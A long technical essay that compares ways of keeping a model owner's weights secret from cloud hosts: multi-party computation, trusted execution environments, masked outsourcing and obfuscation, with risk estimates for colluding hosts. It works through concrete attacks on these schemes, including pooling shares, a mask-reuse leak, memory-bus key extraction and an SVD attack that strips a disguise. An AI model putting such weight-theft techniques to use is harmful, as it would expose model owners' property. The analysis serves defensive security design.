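The owner should check how such a protocol finishes, though. In some designs, once the servers have identified one of them as honest, they give it everybody's secrets and it completes the computation alone. The formal definition of security allows this because an honest server is not the adversary, but it would still put the complete weights on one rented machine, which the owner wanted to avoid. Other designs guarantee an answer without doing this.

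### How two servers read the weights

Server 1 holds 40 and 93, and server 2 holds 93 and 76. Together they have 40, 93 and 76, which add up to 209, or 7 modulo 101. With Shamir's scheme, servers 1 and 2 would double the 27 and subtract 47, which also gives 7. They can recover every weight in the model the same way.

To do this, somebody at each of the two firms copies a file of shares, and one of them adds up the shares on a computer that has no connection to the service. They don't need a prompt, or even a running protocol. The service doesn't change, so the owner, the client and the firm running the third server see nothing unusual.

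Malicious security doesn't prevent this theft. Its checks catch servers that send incorrect messages, and these two servers send only correct ones. A security theorem that assumes at most one corrupt server out of three doesn't cover two. SPDZ, by contrast, would still protect the weights if two of three parties pooled everything they had.

An old backup from server 1 can also be combined with a file stolen from server 2 a year later, because the weights stay the same. The servers can prevent this by regularly generating fresh random numbers that sum to zero, adding them to the three shares, and deleting the old versions. This helps against an intruder who breaks into one firm at a time, but not against two firms that combine their current shares. Nobody outside the firms can verify that a server deleted its old shares.

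### What the weaker guarantee buys

*Puma* (2023) was an early three-server system that ran secure inference on LLaMA-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, in about five minutes. It assumes that the servers are semi-honest. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) uses replicated sharing and allows one of the three servers to be malicious. It provides only security with abort, so any one server can still stop the service, and it lacks the better availability that honest-majority protocols can offer.

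Mosformer's main contribution is a way to compare secret-shared numbers, which transformers do constantly and which is much harder than multiplying them. One server prepares random keys for the other two, which then compare a masked number using a single exchange of messages. A malicious server could hand out bad keys, so the recipients check them. All three pairs of servers also run the comparison, so a false result from one pair doesn't match the others and the protocol aborts.

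Cheng and colleagues tested Mosformer on BERT-base and the smallest GPT-2, both with somewhat over 100 million weights. On a one-gigabit-per-second local network, it took 39 seconds to run GPT-2 on a prompt of 64 tokens (word fragments), after 274 seconds of preprocessing. The servers exchanged about 37 gigabytes in all. BumbleBee, the semi-honest two-party protocol, needed no preprocessing on the same machines, took 124 seconds and exchanged under 3 gigabytes. Mosformer is faster once the prompt arrives, but slower overall.

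The extra work protects the owner against a server that sends false messages. Cheng and colleagues found no two-party system that offers this protection for transformers and called building one an open challenge. They also concluded in 2025 that running modern large language models under cryptographic protection was still impractical.

In *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Computation Protocols for Deep Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to speed up Shamir sharing for larger groups by storing several values at different points on one polynomial, so that a single multiplication handles all of them. Their protocol is semi-honest, and the packing uses up some of the randomness that protects against collusion. If a polynomial of degree d carries k values, the protocol tolerates only d − k + 1 colluding servers. With 21 servers, d is 10, so the protocol tolerates ten colluding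 servers when each polynomial carries one value, seven when it carries four, and three when it carries eight.

The table gives their results for VGG16, an image classifier, with 21 servers on a simulated long-distance network. The last column applies the one-in-five assumption to those thresholds.

| Protocol | Values per polynomial | Colluders tolerated | Traffic per server | Total time | Chance that more are corrupt |
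|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Xie and Yu | 1 | 7 | 3,172 MB | 1,269 s | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 | 7 | 1,338 MB | 1,045 s | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 3 | 854 MB | 814 s | 63% |

A threshold of ten would bring that chance down to about 0.1%, so large groups can make an honest majority quite safe if the servers are independent. Packing eight values saves a few minutes but loses that safety. Four colluding servers would start to learn something about the weights, although it takes eleven to recover a packed group completely. On a fast local network, packing hardly changed the total time.

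*Scalable Honest-majority MPC for Machine Learning from Mixed Secret Sharings* (Li, Hao and Chen, 2026) also assumes an honest majority. It packs values only for the nonlinear steps and uses ordinary Shamir sharing for matrix multiplication. Compared with Liu, Xie and Yu's system, its protocol cuts communication by a factor of 3.6 to 6.1 and runs 1.5 to 4.3 times as fast over long distances.

Both comparisons use a baseline with a known flaw. Zhang and colleagues report that one of its shortcuts, which did part of each comparison operation in a single round of messages, leaked private information, so they replaced it with a slower step before measuring. The leak did not depend on collusion, so even a perfect choice of servers would not have protected the owner from it.

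### A helper who knows the masks

Another way to avoid the heavy work of generating triples is to get them from a trusted party. *SPRINT* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026) uses two semi-honest servers and a trusted dealer who supplies the triples in advance. Like other two-party protocols, it doesn't rely on an honest majority. But the dealer knows the random numbers that mask the weights, so the dealer and either server could together unmask the weights.

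SPRINT also saves work by keeping about 99% of the weights public. The owner takes RoBERTa, a freely available language model with 125 million weights, and trains a small add-on on private data. The servers hold the public weights openly and keep only the secret part of the add-on and the final classification layers as shares. This cut the time for the matrix multiplications from 10.4 to 2.3 seconds. A complete run still took 33 seconds on a local network and over five minutes on a regional one, because the prompt is secret and the nonlinear steps have to work on shares. The method suits a company that has adapted an open model, but it can't help an owner whose weights are all secret.

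Asterisk, a 2024 framework, gives the dealer's role to a semi-honest helper that contributes no input and receives no output. A malicious adversary may control all but one of the other parties, or an adversary may observe everything the helper sees, but not both. Wang, Dong and colleagues adapted Asterisk to neural networks.

Suppose a weight of 7 is hidden by adding a mask of 30. Each of seven parties knows the masked value, 37, and holds a share of the mask, while the helper knows the whole mask. Any six parties who pool their shares still learn nothing about the weight, because they can't recover the mask. The helper learns nothing about the weight alone, because it never sees the 37. But the helper and any one party can together subtract 30 from 37 and recover the weight.

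The design is fast because the helper knows the masks of both the weight and the activation. It can multiply the masks directly and send out shares of the product, which replaces the encryption that SPDZ needs. The helper also makes the protocol fair, though fairness matters little for a hosted model.

If the helper has the same one-in-five chance of being corrupt as everyone else, three parties and a helper have a 10% chance of losing the weights, no better than three servers with an honest majority. Adding parties increases the risk, to 15% with six, because a corrupt helper has more parties to collude with. The arrangement is worthwhile when the owner knows a potential helper who is much more reliable than the hosts. With three parties and a helper that has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being corrupt, the risk falls to 1.3%.

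The owner could be the helper, if the client accepts that the owner and one party could together read the prompt. But for every prompt, the owner would have to multiply matrices of fresh masks as large as the model's own matrices, which takes about as much multiplication as running the model. It could do this in advance, when its computers are idle, but an owner that rents a cloud because it lacks computers would gain little.

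Wang, Dong and colleagues compared their system with MD-SONIC, a dishonest-majority protocol without a helper, on two image classifiers. With LeNet, a small model, their system classified a handwritten digit in 0.1 seconds on a simulated local network, compared with 1.7 for MD-SONIC. On a simulated slow network, it took 1.9 seconds, compared with 3.5. With AlexNet, a much larger model from 2012, their system classified a full-size photograph on the local network in 62 seconds, compared with 324 for MD-SONIC, but it sent 590 megabytes of data, compared with 34.

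The helper accounts for only part of the speedup. The largest gains came from ReLU, the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, which took 0.5 seconds instead of 67 in the largest test. Wang, Dong and colleagues approximate it with a polynomial that is accurate only between −5 and 5, and they add layers to the network to keep its numbers in that range. The largest convolution, which consists of multiplications and additions, took 1.1 seconds instead of 2.7. The fast version of the polynomial works only with two parties plus the helper. Any two of these three can together read the weights, as in Mosformer, but Mosformer tolerates a malicious server in any of its three positions, while this protocol assumes the helper is not malicious.

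One of the shortcuts also undermines the secrecy of the weights. Asterisk gives every product a fresh random mask, while Wang, Dong and colleagues reuse the product of the two masks they already have. Let the activation 5 have the mask 12, so that everyone knows 17. The product 35 then gets the mask 30 × 12, or 57 modulo 101, and everyone learns 35 + 57 = 92. A party that knows the activation is 5 can work out that its mask is 12. The weight's mask is 37 − w, so

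5w + 12 × (37 − w) = 92 (modulo 101),

and the only solution is w = 7. A host with a customer account knows the numbers that enter the first layer, because it wrote the prompt. It could therefore recover weights in that layer without the helper's cooperation. A real layer adds up many products, so each result gives only one equation for many weights, but the host can send more prompts to get more equations.

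Fresh masks, as in Asterisk, would remove this leak with little overhead. In the tests with two parties on a local network, they doubled the preprocessing time for a batch of multiplications from 10 to 20 milliseconds and left the online time at 13 milliseconds.

### Separate firms under contract

Assuming that servers don't collude can make private inference much more efficient when only the prompt is secret. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a client use a model with public weights on two servers that may both be malicious but don't collude. Neither server learns the prompt, and the client can check the answer using information that the model's owner publishes with the weights. The servers do no more work than they would to run the model normally, and the protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as the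 best earlier system. A client can use Llama 2-70B while storing 179 megabytes instead of 140 gigabytes. The protocol doesn't protect secret weights, because the servers work with a model that anybody can download.

Defenders of the weaker guarantee would say that an owner can choose servers that are unlikely to collude. Capano and colleagues argue that if the servers are spread over different providers, a breach at one doesn't expose everything. They point out that Firefox already collects usage data through two independent servers, on the assumption that the two won't collude. An owner could hire three cloud companies and forbid them by contract to exchange secret shares, with damages large enough to deter them. A company that wanted to steal the model would have to propose the theft to a competitor, which might report it.

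It may also be fairer to compare honest-majority protocols with what owners do now than with SPDZ. A company that puts its unencrypted weights on one cloud already relies on a contract, and it can lose them if that one host is dishonest. Under the one-in-five assumption, moving to three servers with an honest majority cuts the risk from 20% to 10%. The proportional reduction is larger if the firms are more reliable. At one in a hundred, the risk falls from 1% to 0.03%.

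However, a contract deters firms only if a breach is likely to be discovered, and two firms can combine their shares without leaving any evidence in the service. The owner would have to rely on a whistleblower, or on recognising its model when somebody else sells it. Firms also have more to gain from colluding than they do with browser statistics, since the weights of a leading model could be very valuable to both. And contracts don't bind an intruder who breaks into two firms, or a government that can order both to hand over their shares. An owner who relies on this assumption should therefore look for firms in different jurisdictions with different staff and software, because a flaw in a program that two of them use could expose both sets of shares.

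## The case for a small trusted machine: secure hardware and masked outsourcing

MPC imitates a trusted third party by passing messages between machines. An owner who splits the weights among several firms this way has to guess how likely those firms are to collude. With secure hardware, chip makers try to build such a party as a machine whose own operator can't see inside. The owner then has to guess how likely the machine is to keep its operator out.

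Such a machine is a trusted execution environment (TEE). The processor encrypts the program's memory and isolates the program from everything else on the server, including the operating system and the host's administrators. Inside the TEE, the model runs on ordinary numbers, without shares or triples. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) reports that, in an unaudited prototype, a TEE added less than 1% to the response time of Qwen-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on prompts of about 8,000 tokens. MPC is far slower. Mosformer needed about five minutes in total to run a model about 250 times smaller on a much shorter prompt.

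For large models, the TEE has to include a GPU. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes tests in which CPUs with TEEs ran the smallest LLaMA 2, with 7 billion weights, at a usable speed and for less money than a GPU. But the CPUs couldn't fetch data from memory fast enough for the version with 70 billion weights. Nvidia's recent server GPUs can be part of a TEE through a confidential mode, in which the CPU and GPU encrypt the traffic between them.

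A TEE appeals to an owner because it relies on only one assumption, that the host won't break into it. If the host is less likely to do that than several firms are to collude, the owner would be safer with the TEE. The service would also be far faster. But TEE failures are not independent. Thousands of servers use the same chip, and anyone who finds a flaw in it may be able to exploit it on all of them.

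### How the weights get into the machine

The owner encrypts the weights before uploading them, so the host can't read the file it stores. The decryption key then has to reach the right program in a genuine TEE without the host learning it. Attestation makes this possible. The processor signs a statement of which code is running in the TEE, using a key that the processor's maker has certified. The statement identifies the code by a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the program.

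Much of the work on TEEs for AI aims to protect prompts, but the same technology can protect weights. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published *Confidential Inference Systems*, a white paper on the design and risks of such systems, in June 2025. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference.

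The confidential-computing company OPAQUE released an open standard for doing so, the Weight Custody Manifest, in September 2026. It is meant for labs whose customers want to run a frontier model on infrastructure that the customers control, so the client is also the host. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the exchange. The program in the TEE asks a key broker for a challenge, which is a single-use number. The CPU, and the GPU if the owner requires it, attest to the challenge together with the program's fingerprint and a key for encrypting the reply. The broker checks the signatures and the hardware makers' certificates, including whether any certificate has been revoked. It sends the key to the weights only if everything meets the conditions that the owner signed, and it encrypts that key so that only this program can open it.

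The challenge prevents the host from replaying an old statement, and the reply key prevents it from diverting the answer to another machine. The owner can also withdraw access later, which would block the next launch but couldn't recall weights that somebody had already copied.

OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at two cloud companies. The public demonstration is much weaker evidence because it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 public tests check the protocol's logic against synthetic certificates and skip the GPU's signatures, so even if they all pass, an owner still has to test the actual machine.

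### What a valid attestation can't rule out

An attestation identifies the code in the TEE, but that code may have security flaws. Miller describes break-ins at two companies that sell private inference. One of them, NEAR AI, ran a common model-serving program called SGLang inside its TEEs. SGLang's functions for updating weights can run incoming data as code, so they are supposed to require a password, which NEAR AI had never set. In November 2026 an attacker reached one of these functions through a second flaw, in NEAR AI's own proxy, and ran malicious code even though the hardware worked as designed. At the other company, Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection.

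These services are meant to protect prompts, but malicious code inside a TEE could read secret weights just as easily. A model owner can reduce this risk by approving only software that it has reviewed itself, although reviewers sometimes miss flaws. The company teemoon had examined every NEAR AI release since July and had flagged the missing password in August, but it overlooked both flaws that the attacker combined. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, missed a weakness in the encryption of another service, Venice.

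A dishonest host also has physical access to the hardware, which these attackers lacked. In *TEE.Fail*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, Chuang, Seto and colleagues attached a device to the connection between a server's processor and its memory. By observing the encrypted traffic, they recovered secrets from the TEE, including keys that sign attestations. Somebody with such a key can attest that approved code is running in a TEE when it is running in the open. As Pogorelec points out, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it. The broker would hand over the decryption key for the weights, and the owner would see a successful check.

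Intel and AMD have responded to such attacks by saying that their TEEs are not designed to stop attackers who have physical access to the memory. That is reasonable for customers worried about remote hackers or other tenants on the same server, but it is little help to a model owner whose adversary runs the data centre. The damage is also greater than in MPC, because a host that breaks into the TEE gets the whole model instead of one party's shares.

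### Passing the work to GPUs that nobody trusts

An owner could guard a few machines much more closely than a whole cluster, or even keep them on its own premises. Confidential GPUs are also scarcer than ordinary ones. Both are reasons to make the trusted part small and leave the heavy computation to other machines.

Most of that work is multiplying a matrix (a grid of weights) by a vector (a list of activations). In *Sublinear-Overhead Secure Linear Algebra on a Dishonest Server*, Braverman and Newman (2025) show how a trusted machine can hand this multiplication to a dishonest server while hiding both the matrix and the vector. They start from a variant of Beaver's trick.

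Take the weight 7 and the activation 5 again, with all arithmetic modulo 101. The trusted machine adds a mask of 30 to the weight and a mask of 12 to the activation, and sends 37 and 17 to an untrusted GPU. The GPU multiplies them and returns 629, which is 23 modulo 101. This contains the product that the machine wants and two unwanted terms:

(7 + 30) × (5 + 12) = 7 × 5 + 7 × 12 + 30 × 17.

The trusted machine has all of these numbers, so it can subtract 84 and 510 from 23 to get 35 modulo 101. The GPU stores the masked weight once and uses it for every prompt, while each activation gets a new mask. A host with a customer account might know that the activation is 5, but from that it can work out only the activation's mask. It never sees the unmasked result, which would let it work out the weight.

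So far, masking doubles the trusted machine's work, because it does two multiplications to avoid one. The same is true of a whole matrix. Multiplying a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix of weights by a vector takes 100 million multiplications, one for each weight. To remove the masks, the trusted machine would have to multiply the weights by the vector's mask and the matrix's mask by the masked vector, which takes 200 million.

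### Masks with a hidden shortcut

The way out is a trapdoored matrix. It looks random to everyone else, but its maker knows a quick way to multiply by it.

In a simple version, every column of the mask is a multiple of one secret column. The trusted machine multiplies each activation by its column's multiplier, adds up the results, and multiplies the secret column by the sum. This takes 20,000 multiplications instead of 100 million. But such a mask is also easy to remove. A host that knew one row and one column of the weights could work out the secret column and all the multipliers, and so recover every other weight.

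Braverman and Newman's masks are harder for the host to work out. Each column is a mixture of many public random columns in secret proportions, plus random errors in a few secret places. The host could find the proportions by solving ordinary linear equations if there were no errors, but the errors make some of the equations false, and the host doesn't know which. The assumption that nobody can feasibly tell such columns from random numbers is called learning parity with noise (LPN). Cryptographers also use it for pseudorandom correlation generators. LPN resembles learning with errors (LWE), a lattice problem, but in LWE every equation is slightly off, while in LPN a few are completely wrong and the rest are exact.

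The number of public columns can't be small, because an attacker could then pick equations at random until a set contained no errors, and solve them. With enough columns to be safe, the shortcut saves only a constant factor. Braverman and Newman therefore pass part of the unmasking to the untrusted server, under another layer of masks, and repeat this several times.

For a matrix with m rows and n columns, the trusted machine's work then grows in proportion to (m + n) × n^ε, where ε is below 1 and depends on how strong a version of LPN one accepts. If ε is close to zero, doubling both m and n roughly doubles the trusted work and quadruples the untrusted work. Later constructions use error-correcting codes to remove the factor n^ε, so the trusted work grows in proportion to m + n. The untrusted server does little more work than it would for an unmasked multiplication.

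This secrecy depends entirely on the hardness assumption. The host keeps a complete masked copy of the model, so a later break would expose the weights, as with a recorded SPDZ transcript. The fastest constructions are also the least certain, because they replace LPN's random columns with structured ones. The hardness of these versions is a conjecture, supported mainly by proofs that the known kinds of attack fail. The new quantum algorithm for Ring-LWE also exploits extra structure, although it attacks a different problem.

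Masking still requires trusting the TEE. Anyone who breaks into it finds the trapdoors, which are far smaller than the model. A host already has the masked weights, so it would need to steal only the trapdoors to recover the original weights.

### MOSAIC and Maverick

MOSAIC, which Chiang, Zingg and colleagues released in July 2026, applies masked outsourcing to large language models. It hides both the prompt and the weights from the untrusted GPUs, and it relies on LWE as well as LPN. In *Maverick*, Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) compared MOSAIC's speed with that of their competing system of the same name. They ran MOSAIC's code with its own benchmark on Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion weights. Both systems ran on Nvidia H200 GPUs inside one machine, because the trusted GPU must exchange messages with the others for every matrix and a slow link would delay it.

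| | MOSAIC | Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and untrusted GPUs | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 |
| Prompt tokens processed per second | 211–261 | 645–1,010 |
| Answer tokens generated per second | 1.8 | 18–22 |
| Trusted GPU's time per answer token | 43 ms | 19–27 ms |
| Untrusted GPUs' time per answer token | 479 ms | 22 ms |
| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No |
| Are the GPUs' results verified? | No | Yes |

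The comparison somewhat favors Maverick, because its times exclude mask preparation and MOSAIC's include it. Maverick also solves an easier problem, since it hides only the activations and the untrusted GPU works with weights that anybody can download. The MOSAIC column is the relevant one for an owner of secret weights.

MOSAIC needs three untrusted GPUs because the masked weights take up about 290 gigabytes. Each weight takes four bytes, twice as many as in the usual 16-bit format. MOSAIC is slow, but its trusted GPU is idle more than 90% of the time, so in principle a dozen groups of three untrusted GPUs could share one trusted GPU.

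Whether outsourcing is worthwhile depends on what the trusted GPU could do alone. In Maverick, one untrusted H200 held the whole model and did its large multiplications in 22 milliseconds per token, while the trusted one took 19 to 27 milliseconds for everything else, including the unmasking. A single trusted H200 could probably run the entire model in less than 50 milliseconds per token. MOSAIC's trusted GPU spent 43 milliseconds on its share alone, so outsourcing saved it very little at this size. Outsourcing should save more with larger matrices, because the time for unmasking grows more slowly than the time for multiplying. Merbaum and colleagues timed the basic step of their protocol, which masks only the vector, on an ordinary processor. Doubling the sides of a matrix from 8,192 to 16,384 raised the trusted side's time from 3.2 to 7.3 milliseconds and the time for the plain multiplication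 from 32 to 135 milliseconds. Outsourcing also makes more sense if the model doesn't fit on the confidential GPUs that the owner can get.

MOSAIC doesn't verify results, which is a more serious weakness for secrecy. If the GPU in the example returns 24 instead of 23, the trusted machine passes 36 instead of 35 to the next layer. The host can therefore shift activations to learn about later weights, as the cheating party could in the unprotected version of SPDZ.

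Maverick's check would prevent this. The trusted machine picks secret random coefficients beforehand and uses them to combine the rows of the matrix into one. When the GPU returns a result, the machine combines its entries with the same coefficients. If the result is correct, the sum equals the combined row times the masked activations. A false result passes with probability about one in two billion, and repeating the check with other coefficients lowers that probability further. Merbaum and colleagues use an error-correcting code so that preparing new coefficients takes little computation, and they prove that a check of this kind can make any private protocol for outsourcing such multiplications safe against false results.

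Merbaum and colleagues also describe an extension of their protocol that hides the weights. The owner generates a trapdoored matrix, adds it to the weights and uploads the sum. The trusted side removes both masks as in Braverman and Newman's method, and checks the GPU's work on the masked numbers. On paper, this gives an owner everything in the table at once, with hidden weights, verified results and no added noise, whereas MOSAIC adds a little noise to its outputs. But they have neither built nor timed the extension. With public weights, anyone can do the preparation once for all users, but an owner of secret weights would have to do it privately. Maverick also has to store much more auxiliary data on the trusted side than MOSAIC does, which Merbaum and colleagues regard as a key bottleneck.

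### Lighter disguises

Other designers avoid this overhead with disguises that are simpler to apply and remove. In the usual arrangement, described in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026), the TEE runs the light nonlinear steps itself, sends the disguised weight matrices to an untrusted processor, and corrects each result when it comes back. In *SLIM*, Wang, Guan and colleagues find that the existing schemes with security guarantees are slow, because the TEE has to intervene so often, and that the fast ones are insecure.

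STIP, the system behind the in-car assistant, shuffles the rows and columns of every weight matrix. The shuffles of neighbouring layers match, so the model gives exactly the same answers. The client receives only the shuffles it needs to disguise its input and read the output. Yuan and colleagues run only four simple operations in a TEE, which added about 9% to the response time of a 70-billion-weight model. In a three-month test on a commercial cloud with their own model of that size, STIP as a whole added 12%.

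No other approach in this section has had a comparable production test, and the speed is impressive. The test is weaker evidence of security. Nobody reported a privacy incident in the three months, but a host could have copied the disguised weights and tried to recover the originals elsewhere without triggering a report.

*SLIP* (2024) divides the weights between the two machines instead of disguising them all. The secure machine keeps the part of each matrix that carries most of the valuable information but requires little computation. The untrusted machine gets the rest, which requires most of the computation. The paper presents the scheme as provably secure, with no loss of accuracy. An owner would still want to know how useful the exposed part could become to a thief with the resources to train it further.

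ArrowCloak shows how a plausible disguise can fail. *Game of Arrows* (2025) introduced it after breaking a group of older schemes that scaled and shuffled the columns of a matrix. Scaling keeps the proportions within a column; for example, (2, 4, 6) might become (6, 12, 18). Many companies fine-tune a public model, which changes each column only slightly. An attacker can therefore match the disguised columns to the public ones by their proportions and undo the shuffle.

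To prevent this, ArrowCloak also adds a different multiple of one shared secret column to every column before shuffling. The TEE can remove these additions with little computation, for the same reason that the simple mask with one secret column took little computation. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that an attacker can remove them with little computation too. The attack uses singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find the direction the disguised columns share, and removes it. It then matches what is left to the public model and estimates the remaining scale factors.

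The attack needed no queries to the model and none of its training data. On six combinations of model and task, it matched at least 99.92% of the columns correctly. The reconstructed text and image classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94% to 99.5% of test inputs, and their accuracy differed by at most 1.6 percentage points.

More secret columns would help somewhat. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base, a language model with about 110 million weights. The stolen copy agreed with the original 96% of the time with 64 shared columns and 48% of the time with 512. But the attack still undid the shuffle almost perfectly, and the TEE had to do more work for every column added.

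*Game of Arrows* had argued that removing ArrowCloak's disguise was as hard as solving LWE. To prove this, it needed to show that anyone who could remove the disguise could also solve LWE. It only showed that the disguise could be written as an LWE problem, which doesn't make it hard to remove, because easy problems can take that form too, just as factoring 15 is an easy factoring problem. The numbers in the disguise also lacked the randomness that LWE requires. Chiang and colleagues independently found a flaw in the argument while working on MOSAIC. Trapdoored matrices also rely on a hidden shortcut, but Braverman and Newman did prove that an attacker who could tell their masks from random numbers could also break LPN.

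Liu and colleagues' attack matches the columns against a public base model. A frontier model trained from scratch has no such base, so the attack wouldn't work on it as it stands. But the first step uses only the disguised weights, so a host could often still remove the shared column. The owner would then depend on a shuffle and some scale factors that nobody has shown to be hard to undo.

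## Whether any party is honest when one cloud runs the machines

Supporters and critics of dishonest-majority protocols agree that the weights stay secret as long as at least one party is honest, but they disagree about whether an owner who rents a commercial cloud has such a party. Cryptography can't make a party honest, so the answer depends on who controls each machine.

### How owners place models on a cloud

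Some model owners rent machines and run their own software on them. Others hand the model to a cloud company, which runs the whole service. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, gives customers access to models from many owners through its Bedrock service.

According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, AWS keeps a separate account for each owner's models inside its own cloud, and the owners can't access these accounts. This prevents owners from reading customers' prompts there, but also from logging in to the machines that hold their own weights.

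AWS has also tried to lock its own staff out of Mantle, its newer engine for Bedrock. It calls the design "zero operator access" and promises in *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* that its operators have no technical means of reaching customer data. The programs that handle the weights must also attest to their code through NitroTPM. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* advertises Mantle's "protection for model weights" too.

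These measures should make theft much harder for an individual AWS employee, but they offer less assurance against AWS itself. The zero-access promise covers customer data (prompts and answers), and AWS makes exceptions to it. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for example, AWS stores most customers' traffic for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and its staff may review whatever the filters flag (*Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists the exceptions). There are good reasons for these reviews, but they show that operator access depends on how AWS chooses to set up the service. Nitro is also AWS's own technology, so a model owner who relies on its attestations still has to trust AWS.

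AWS has strong commercial reasons not to copy a customer's model. But only an owner who finds those reasons insufficient needs MPC, and that owner has to plan for AWS trying to copy the model anyway.

### What the hardware exposes while the model runs

An owner who rents machines and runs its own software has more control, but the cloud company still owns the hardware. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how this exposes the weights, which move from the server's main memory to its GPUs when the service starts and stay there unencrypted until it stops. Nvidia's confidential mode controls who may read GPU memory but doesn't encrypt it.

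Jain and colleagues consider three kinds of attack. Another machine in the data centre could reach the GPU's memory over the network or through a modified driver. Somebody else's GPU could read that memory over the fast links between GPUs. A person with physical access could attach a device to the connection between the processor and the GPU and record the weights as they load.

Jain and colleagues' defence, CloakLM, scatters the weights across the GPU's memory, so that a thief gets two-megabyte pieces in random order. They reconstructed 11 gigabytes of an unprotected Llama model from a copy of the memory in about eight hours, but with CloakLM they couldn't reconstruct even a 64-megabyte model in that time. They say they aim to raise the cost of theft, not to provide secrecy. The server's own software can locate each piece, so they assume that its operating system and its hypervisor, the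 program that runs customers' virtual machines, are honest. A cloud company usually controls the hypervisor of the virtual machines it rents out, so it could look up the order of the pieces.

MPC would protect the weights better against all three intruders. A copy of one machine's memory would contain only one party's shares, which are random numbers. But a cloud company that ran all seven parties could copy every machine's memory at the same time, and would then only have to add up the shares to recover the weights. In Jain and colleagues' tests, copying 48 gigabytes from an unprotected GPU took about 45 seconds.

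### Four ways to choose the parties

Whether the guarantee survives depends on who runs the parties. The table assumes a dishonest-majority protocol like SPDZ.

| Who runs the parties | When the weights are lost | Owner's work for each token |
|---|---|---|
| One cloud runs all of them | Whenever that cloud decides to read them | None |
| Several clouds run one each | If all the clouds collude | None |
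| The owner runs one and clouds run the rest | If every cloud colludes and somebody also breaks into the owner's machine | More than running the model alone |
| A client runs one and a cloud runs the other | If the cloud colludes with a client or becomes one | None |

If one cloud runs every party, the security guarantee doesn't hold, because no honest party is left. Putting the parties in separate accounts or data centres doesn't help, because the same company can access all of them.

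A host that runs every party could still read the weights if the owner made the Beaver triples itself and sent them to the parties. The host has all the shares of each weight and can add them up without looking at the triples. The owner's triples would only save the parties the slow preprocessing, as the trusted dealer does in SPRINT. Asterisk's masks don't help either, because the host also has all the shares of the masks and can remove them without the helper. To protect the weights, the owner would have to keep back something the host needs to read them, which it doesn't do if it only deals out random numbers.

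If several clouds run the parties, the owner can split the weights on its own computers, send one share of each weight to each cloud and go offline. The weights are then safe unless all the clouds collude. Capano and colleagues argue that spreading the computation over several providers ensures confidentiality "beyond legal agreements", which is partly true. If two of three providers colluded, they would learn nothing, regardless of their contracts, but the owner still depends on contracts and commercial interests to keep the third from joining them.

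Each of these firms also learns the model's architecture, which may be worth protecting too. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), from the research organisation RAND, points out that such know-how can give a company a substantial advantage. This know-how can also leak in a short conversation, which MPC does not prevent.

If the owner runs one of the parties, it has to trust only itself to keep the weights safe, because even if all the hosts collude, they lack the owner's share. The owner would also hold a share of every prompt, but it couldn't read the prompts unless all the hosts helped.

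The difficulty is how much the owner would have to store and compute. Each share is at least as large as the number it hides. A model with 70 billion weights takes 140 gigabytes in the usual 16-bit format. With 64-bit shares, the owner's shares of the weights would take 560 gigabytes, and its shares of the authentication tags another 560. The owner also has to compute with these shares for every token. With Beaver triples, each party does two multiplications per weight, on larger numbers, where the ordinary model needs one.

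So the owner would need more computing power to join the protocol than to run the model alone. An owner with that much hardware has little reason to rent a cloud. Masked outsourcing can reduce the owner's computation, but the secrecy of the weights then also depends on the masks.

If a client and a cloud are the only two parties, they can recover the weights by colluding, so the arrangement cannot protect the weights of a service that the cloud itself can sign up for. It makes more sense when the client is a single organisation that the owner knows, such as a government department with its own data centre. The protection is then no weaker than splitting the weights between two separate firms, although the client would have to store and process the 560 gigabytes of shares. Each further client adds risk, because the cloud needs help from only one of them. If each of 20 clients has an independent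 1% chance of colluding, the chance that at least one does is 18%.

### When several hosts fail together

Of these arrangements, only the one with several clouds lets an owner go offline and still offer the model to the public without giving it to a single firm. It relies on the hosts not being compromised together. If each of three hosts independently has a one-in-ten chance of being compromised, the chance that all three are compromised is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the chance that at least two are is 0.028.

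If there is also a 0.02 chance of an event that compromises all three at once, the chance of losing all three rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 0.021, and the chance of losing at least two rises to about 0.047. The table gives these figures as percentages, with a single host and a group of seven for comparison.

| What it takes to lose the weights | Independent hosts | With a 2% common cause |
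|---|---|---|
| The only host is compromised | 10% | 11.8% |
| At least two of three are (honest-majority protocol) | 2.8% | 4.7% |
| All three are (dishonest-majority protocol) | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| All seven are (dishonest-majority protocol) | 0.00001% | 2.0% |

An honest-majority protocol is 28 times as likely to lose the weights as a dishonest-majority one when the hosts are independent, but only a little over twice as likely when a common cause can compromise them all. Going from three hosts to seven then reduces the risk by almost nothing, because the same event would compromise every host. Halving the chance of that event would cut the risk with three hosts to 1.1%, which no number of extra hosts could achieve.

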